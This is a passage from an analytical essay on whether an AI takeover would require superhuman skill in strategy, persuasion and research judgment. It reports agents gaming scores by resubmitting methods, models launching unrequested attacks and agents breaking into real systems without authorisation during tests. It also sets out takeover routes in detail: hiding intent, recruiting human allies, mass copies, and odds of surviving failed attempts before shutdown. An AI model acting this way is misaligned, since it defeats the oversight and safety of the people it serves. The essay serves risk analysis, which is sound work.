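The test didn't require the agents to choose a question, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. Their judgment failed later. They started with their most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial datasets, dropped it when the test failed and moved on to something less interesting. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unusual data, then argued that no method of that kind could work, which one of the question's authors called "a huge leap".

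AI reviewers criticised the drafts for many of the same reasons as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, although both had more than half of their model budget left. Because both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or simply reject everything, so it doesn't establish that they could provide the missing reward. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing papers concentrate on technical validity and give novelty less weight than experts do.

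Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Several of the researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made most of the same mistakes. It found better data but spent its whole model budget in about two days. The researchers plan further tests with newer models.

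### Agents working with a score

The same model did much better on a different kind of research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small models. They studied ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests, all of which public benchmarks already measured. For each benchmark, the score was

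share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 2% on another, the geometric mean of the two would be only 10%, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

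Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and saw what the others had tried. The winning methods for all ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, so their success wasn't only luck in the scoring. A monitoring system flagged cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score.

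Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 that were scored. This kind of search is cheap, though. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 a researcher would earn for eight hours at the study's rate.

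The agents didn't need unusual research taste. In the work on flattery, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, taken from earlier research. Starting from a human expert's idea didn't improve the results, although all the agents had first read a survey of human research.

These agents' methods were scored, which probably explains much of the contrast with Kirgis and colleagues' results. An agent with a bad method found out within the hour and could copy a better one, whereas the agents working on open questions had to decide for themselves whether an approach was failing. The tasks differed in other ways too. The ten problems were well studied, and each experiment was small. People had also already done much of the difficult work by choosing which failures mattered and building benchmarks for them.

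### What the laboratories report

AI companies publish their own measurements of automated research, which outsiders can't check. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks lasting several days under human direction. According to Help Net Security, the company's records showed agents contributing more at every stage of research but still rarely doing high-level planning.

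OpenAI reports in its newer update that agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Writing that code is execution, and agents do it badly, so these figures don't simply separate judgment from execution. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents struggle with research judgment and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

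The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. In a survey question about keeping the agents for three months, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of their team's computing power. This shows that researchers find agents valuable, but it doesn't measure how much faster research is advancing.

Anthropic's comparison of its models' next steps with its researchers' wrong turns comes closer to measuring judgment, but it covered only decisions within projects that people had already chosen. Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale for rating automation has a similar limitation. At level 4, AI "leads" a task, completing most of it from a general request while a person supervises. A company could reach level 4 on most of its tasks while people still made every decision about what to study.

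### Shared errors and false confidence

Automated research could also go wrong without anyone noticing. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable AI is safe. They argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

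The main concern is research in which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory honesty test implies about how a model behaves outside the laboratory. AI agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't catch. They may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

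Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't secretly working against its developers. Suppose the developers start with even odds, and each paper halves the odds that the model is deceptive. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, there is a 10% chance that the theory is false, and the papers are worthless if it is. Then

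probability of deception ≈ 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about 50 times as high, even though no paper contains an error in its data or calculations. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share such assumptions, and they could produce far more papers than people can read.

Human researchers also make the same mistakes as one another. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. Experiments and the theory of relativity eventually corrected this belief. Waiting for such a correction is riskier in AI safety, because the decisive test may be releasing a dangerous model.

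One reply is that automated researchers only need to match ordinary human judgment, which is a modest standard. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than guessing, and conference committees would reject half of each other's choices. If safety research already depends on people this unreliable, slightly better agents should improve it.

This is a good argument about individual researchers, but science also benefits from researchers making different mistakes. If 101 independent researchers are each right 60% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of a model that always agree are no more accurate together than one copy, so if each is right 70% of the time, so is the majority. Agents could therefore beat the average researcher and still do worse than the research community they replaced. Using models from several companies would help,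 but only to the extent that their training led them to make different mistakes.

### Replacing taste with cheap experiments

Research judgment matters to the other four fields because better AI research could produce better ways to train AI in strategy, planning, forecasting and persuasion. If agents can do that research by trying huge numbers of ideas, limited taste might not hold back progress for long.

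How well this works depends on how long each experiment takes and how many can run at once. Suppose one idea in 200 succeeds, and a researcher with excellent taste can find a success in 20 tries. If a test takes half an hour and five can run at once, 200 tests take 20 hours and good taste saves 18 of them. If a test takes a month and only one can run at a time, good taste reduces the search from nearly 17 years to 20 months. Agents can test ideas on small models first, but the results have to hold for large ones. Chen and colleagues' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones they started with, but the largest commercial models may be hundreds of times as large.

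Work that agents can't do also limits the overall gain. If people spend 20% of their research time on judgment and AI makes the other 80% ten times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

Even if the other work took no time, the speed-up couldn't exceed fivefold. OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and computing power to become a tighter constraint. However, Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from improving measurable scores, agents with mediocre research taste could do most of the work.

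Forecasting would probably benefit first, because agents could compare many training methods on the same recent events. Agents could also search for better ways to train persuaders, using simulated listeners for most tests and paying for real conversations only to check the best candidates. Strategy would be harder, because agents could produce 150 versions of the union's negotiator in a weekend but would have no reliable score for choosing between them. They might instead try to build a more realistic simulated employer. If the union could find enough records of past negotiations, the agents could score each attempt by how well it predicted what real employers did.

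## Whether an AI takeover needs superhuman skill in these fields

The fifth premise claims that an AI takeover needs superhuman skill in fields such as planning a campaign, negotiating a settlement or choosing a research question. If that is true, and AI never becomes better than the best people in these fields, people would be safe from a takeover. Whether any AI system would seek control is a separate question.

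### Why strategy and persuasion seem decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known list of relevant skills in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises his six "superpowers". The last column of the table below compares them with the fields that lack automatic verifiers.

| Ability | Use in a takeover | Fields it draws on |
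|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more capable | Research judgment, along with checkable coding |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | Strategy, planning and forecasting |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control and winning support | Persuasion |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, escaping control | Mostly checkable |
| Technology research | Creating weapons and surveillance | Partly checkable |
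| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest | Partly checkable |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, a standard far beyond what the best single team could meet. In his takeover scenario, an AI system first becomes good at improving itself, then prepares a long-term plan while appearing cooperative, and finally acts in the open.

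Strategy matters most while the system is preparing in secret. People would own the power stations and data centres, and they would respond to whatever they noticed. Suppose a system makes one attempt after another. Each attempt has a chance p of success, and each failure has a chance d of leading people to shut the system down for good. If these chances stay the same,

chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + d − pd)

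If an AI system has a 5% chance of succeeding at each takeover attempt, and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of getting it switched off, it eventually succeeds about 10% of the time. If the chance of being switched off after a failure is 10%, it succeeds 34% of the time, and if that chance is 2%, it succeeds 72% of the time. A better strategist would be more likely to succeed at each attempt and less likely to be switched off after a failure. Persuasion would help too, since people are less likely to switch off a system they trust.

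Takeover is also an extreme case of a task without feedback, so if training can't make AI better than humans at strategy, it is hard to see how a system would become superhuman at taking over.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would lose a conflict with superhuman AI. They compare it to playing chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program that anyone can predict will win, even without being able to predict its moves. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that such an opponent would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively, and that it could prepare many attempts at once, only one of which would have to work. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists "strategic scheming" among the abilities that could let superhuman AI destroy humanity quickly, though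 it sets out this argument to criticise it.

The chess comparison assumes both sides start with the same pieces. Stockfish would lose to a decent club player if it started without its queen and rooks, so skill can't make up for every disadvantage. An AI that prepares many takeover attempts also gives people more chances to discover one. Lawfare's review of the book treats it as an open question whether an AI system with harmful goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

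Even if these arguments succeed, they show only that superhuman skill would be enough for a takeover. The same writers disagree with the premise that a takeover is impossible without it. MIRI's minimum estimate of superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant human scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as normal, or almost 200 years of thinking every week. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" to win, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without breaks. Bostrom suggests that a system with strong AI research skills could use them to build the social skills it lacks.

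MIRI acknowledges that the benefits of speed are limited. If physical tests take up a tenth of the time in an engineering project, faster thinking can't make the project more than ten times as fast unless it also reduces the need for tests.

### Numbers instead of genius

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who writes the Cold Takes blog, argues that AI systems could win with roughly human abilities. He imagines a system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He assumes that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run the system for

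10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, a workforce about 6% the size of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

No data centre in 2026 could come close to completing the training run of 10^30 operations that Karnofsky assumed in a practical time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest one operating, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Suppose that each of its chips, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly right for Nvidia's older H100. The whole site would then perform about 2.7 × 10^20 operations a second and take more than a century to finish Karnofsky's run. A four-month training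 run there would use about 2.8 × 10^27 operations. By Karnofsky's method, the same amount of computing could run about 900,000 copies for a year, less than a three-hundredth of his figure. The site could run about 2.7 million copies at a time, somewhat more than the number of people in the US armed forces and reserves.

However, Karnofsky may have overestimated how much computing each copy needs. DeepSeek's V3 model uses about 7 × 10^10 operations per token, so 10^14 operations a second could in principle produce more than 1,000 tokens a second, hundreds of times as fast as a person types. V3 can't do everything a remote worker can, and moving data around a chip slows it down in practice. But if a human-level system used ten times as much computing per token, the site's output could still match that of a few hundred million typists. The size of the workforce is therefore uncertain by a factor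 of about 100.

Karnofsky's conclusion depends at least as much on the assumption that the copies would coordinate against people. A million copies can search software for flaws or test research ideas in parallel, but their numbers help less with judgment, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

People could also switch off the servers to stop a takeover. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could recruit human allies, or hide what they were doing, until they controlled computers and equipment that people couldn't easily shut down, though he describes these scenarios as speculative. The systems would also have to deceive or win over many people without anyone raising the alarm. Human spies and fraudsters manage this for a while without superhuman skill, but a takeover might require doing it on a larger scale and for longer than any human group has.

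### What small forces have conquered

History provides some evidence about how much skill a weaker side needs to win. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes three conquests by small European forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and had captured Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital, by 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although the other side had more cannons in several of his battles.

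Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors' technology helped but can't explain their success by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the conquerors also had strategic and diplomatic cunning that was "better but not that much better" than their opponents', mainly because they had more experience of conquest. The Portuguese, for example, had been taking ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century.

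Many historians give more of the credit to local allies. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Tlaxcalans and other peoples had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and may have believed they were using him. Much of the evidence for the conquerors' cunning is also suspect, because it comes from the Spaniards' own letters and memoirs. Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire* that these writings presented an exploitative conquest as a just war.

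Another explanation is disease, which books such as Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* treat as a major cause of European conquest. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had led the city after Cortés fled, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already taken an earlier emperor hostage before the epidemic, that smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He repeated his argument in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk he gave later, after reading more history.

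Luck may also have mattered, since some expeditions failed. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513. Pánfilo de Narváez, a rival whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Kokotajlo argues that luck can't fully explain the conquests because so many successful conquerors came from one small region in one period.

These objections weaken the argument that the conquerors won through cunning, but they don't support the premise. All three leaders were human, so none needed superhuman skill. If they won mostly because of allies and chaos, they needed even less skill than Kokotajlo thinks, though they also needed the right conditions. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* similarly attributes Cortés's victory to modest advantages in information, coordination and willingness to use violence.

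The precedents suggest that a small force needs some advantage over its particular opponents. The Aztecs and Incas had no experience of Europeans, whereas modern governments know about past conquests and have many people studying AI. An AI system that only matched the best human strategists would have no advantage over a government's own strategists, so it would need one elsewhere, perhaps in speed or persuasion. AI is already more persuasive than elite debaters in text.

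### Hacking, weapons and AI research

An AI system might also get its advantage from skills that developers can check automatically. In a hacking exercise, for example, a program can confirm whether an agent reached a protected file. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning to train AI systems to hack, much as they train them to do mathematics.

Companies' own evaluations suggest that this skill is improving quickly. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, about seven months after it first treated a model as "High", the level below. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain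 attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Both figures reflect a model's tendency to go beyond its task as well as its ability to attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems without authorisation during tests.

Breaking into a computer system is easier to check than keeping control of it. The victim may notice, change its defences or disconnect its computers, and a hacker who wants lasting control has to anticipate these responses for months. Superhuman hacking would therefore make a takeover easier, but the AI would probably still need to be at least competent at strategy.

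*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that widely available AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Weapons design is harder to check than hacking, because simulations can be wrong and laboratory tests take time. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

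A weapon could also kill huge numbers of people without giving an AI system control. Data centres depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair equipment. A system that killed those people before it could replace them would eventually stop working. Weapons are a more plausible part of a takeover if the system uses them as a threat, but making threats that people believe and don't resist takes strategic skill.

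Of the checkable skills, AI research is the biggest problem for the premise. If agents used it to find better training methods, later systems might gain superhuman judgment. A takeover might still need superhuman strategy, but the agents that found those methods wouldn't have needed it.

### Access, institutions and defence

Narayanan and Kapoor object that arguments about takeover assume that intelligence automatically brings control. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability, which is the ability to do a task well, and power, which is the ability to change the world around it. A brilliant prisoner may have great capability but little power. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that human power comes from using tools rather than from intelligence itself. Kapoor said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable AI systems gain real-world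 power only through the choices of people and institutions.

*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase earlier in evolution had no such effect. He suggests that superhuman AI might have as much power over people as people have over mice, or only as much as an elephant has over a mouse.

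Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting an AI's power directly. For example, a company can give an agent access only to the files its task requires, monitor what it does and install fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. They also want governments to focus on making society resilient. They think keeping advanced AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

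These limits could stop a system however good it was at strategy. But they also make agents less useful, so companies have a reason to loosen them. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, which it could hardly have done without extensive access to Anthropic's software. People can also give AI resources without much persuasion. According to AI Frontiers, a language model with an account on X asked for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from its audience.

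If power depends mostly on access, the premise that a takeover needs superhuman skill looks mistaken. A system of ordinary ability might succeed if people had already put it in charge of banks, factories and weapons, while a superhuman strategist with little access might fail. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that their division of labour, in which people keep control, would apply to superintelligent AI, a concept they consider incoherent as usually described. Their argument is therefore more useful for assessing the human-level systems that Karnofsky describes than for answering Yudkowsky and Soares.

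Other sceptics expect defenders with similar tools to keep up with attackers, much as Barak and Edelman expect managers with AI advisers to compete with AI managers. Suppose a program has 20 security flaws, and each search by an AI model has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. An attacker who searches once will almost certainly find at least one. But if the program's owner has already run three searches with the same model and fixed every flaw they found, the attacker's chance falls to about 72%. After ten searches, it is about 1%.

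This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that the owner fixes flaws immediately. A hospital with old equipment might take months to fix them, and a developer's newest model might find flaws before anyone else has the tools to look for them. Karnofsky's more basic objection is that the defenders' AI systems might cooperate with the attackers'. A balance of power between companies and governments wouldn't help people much if the AI systems on every side worked together against them. Whether that could happen depends on the systems' goals, and skill at hacking is weak evidence of what those goals are.

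### Comparing the routes

The table compares the main routes. The last column gives rough estimates of the skill each would take. No one has measured these levels, and they depend on how much access AI systems have and how well people defend themselves.

| Route | Main skills | Do they have automatic verifiers? | Level probably needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system outwits everyone | Strategy, planning, persuasion | No, though developers can measure persuasion | Beyond the best teams |
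| Copies outnumber people | Remote work, coordination | For some of the work | Average to expert, in huge numbers |
| AI gains human allies, as Cortés did | Persuasion, strategy | No, though developers can measure persuasion | Expert, with some advantage over opponents |
| Hacking | Finding flaws, then keeping control | Yes for finding flaws, no for keeping control | Beyond the best teams at hacking, expert at strategy |
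| Weapons | Science, engineering, making threats | For parts of the design | Expert or better at science, expert at strategy |
| AI research produces a stronger system | Coding, experiments, research judgment | Yes where experiments have a score | Expert, with less judgment if experiments are cheap |
| People gradually hand over control | Reliable work in many jobs | For some jobs | Average to expert |

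Only the first route clearly needs the superhuman strategy that the premise describes. The gradual handover may need the least skill. Karnofsky describes a future in which companies and governments use AI to make high-level decisions and to operate vehicles and military drones, because it is profitable. The AI systems behave well until they have an opportunity to act together. They still have to recognise that opportunity, but people have already done much of the preparation by giving them these roles.

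The routes can also support one another. A system that earned money through ordinary work could pay for more copies of itself, and those copies could do AI research. So if the system can switch between routes, blocking one lowers the overall risk by less than it seems to.

### How a lasting ceiling would change the risk

If AI never passed human level in these fields, the risk of takeover would fall most where success depends on a long, secret plan. Mediocre strategists would make more mistakes that people could detect, and each failed attempt would give people a chance to improve their defences. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting quickly once they see a chance to act together and win.

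On other routes, the limit might only cause a delay. Suppose mediocre judgment means a group of AI systems needs eight times as many copies to achieve the same result. If the number of copies that available computers can run doubles every year, the group reaches that number three years later. The delay could still be valuable if people used it to strengthen security or learn how to control AI. It would end early if AI research produced a way to train better judgment.

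The limit could also make some kinds of harm more likely by leaving AI strong at attack and weak at judgment. For example, a system might attack whenever it estimates its chance of success at more than 50%. If it faced 100 opportunities, each with a true chance of 10%, it would never attack if its forecasts were accurate. With poor judgment, it might put its chances above 50% in 30 cases, attack each time and succeed about three times. The roughly 27 failed attacks could still disable hospitals or power grids. A system that forecasts accurately isn't necessarily safer in the long run, though, because it might wait for a better opportunity.

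Poor judgment would also make AI less useful to defenders. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that rapid progress will force society to make major decisions much faster than its institutions were designed to. AI could help if it improved people's collective reasoning. But if it became superhuman at finding security flaws while remaining an ordinary policy adviser, governments would face new threats sooner without getting much better at choosing a response.
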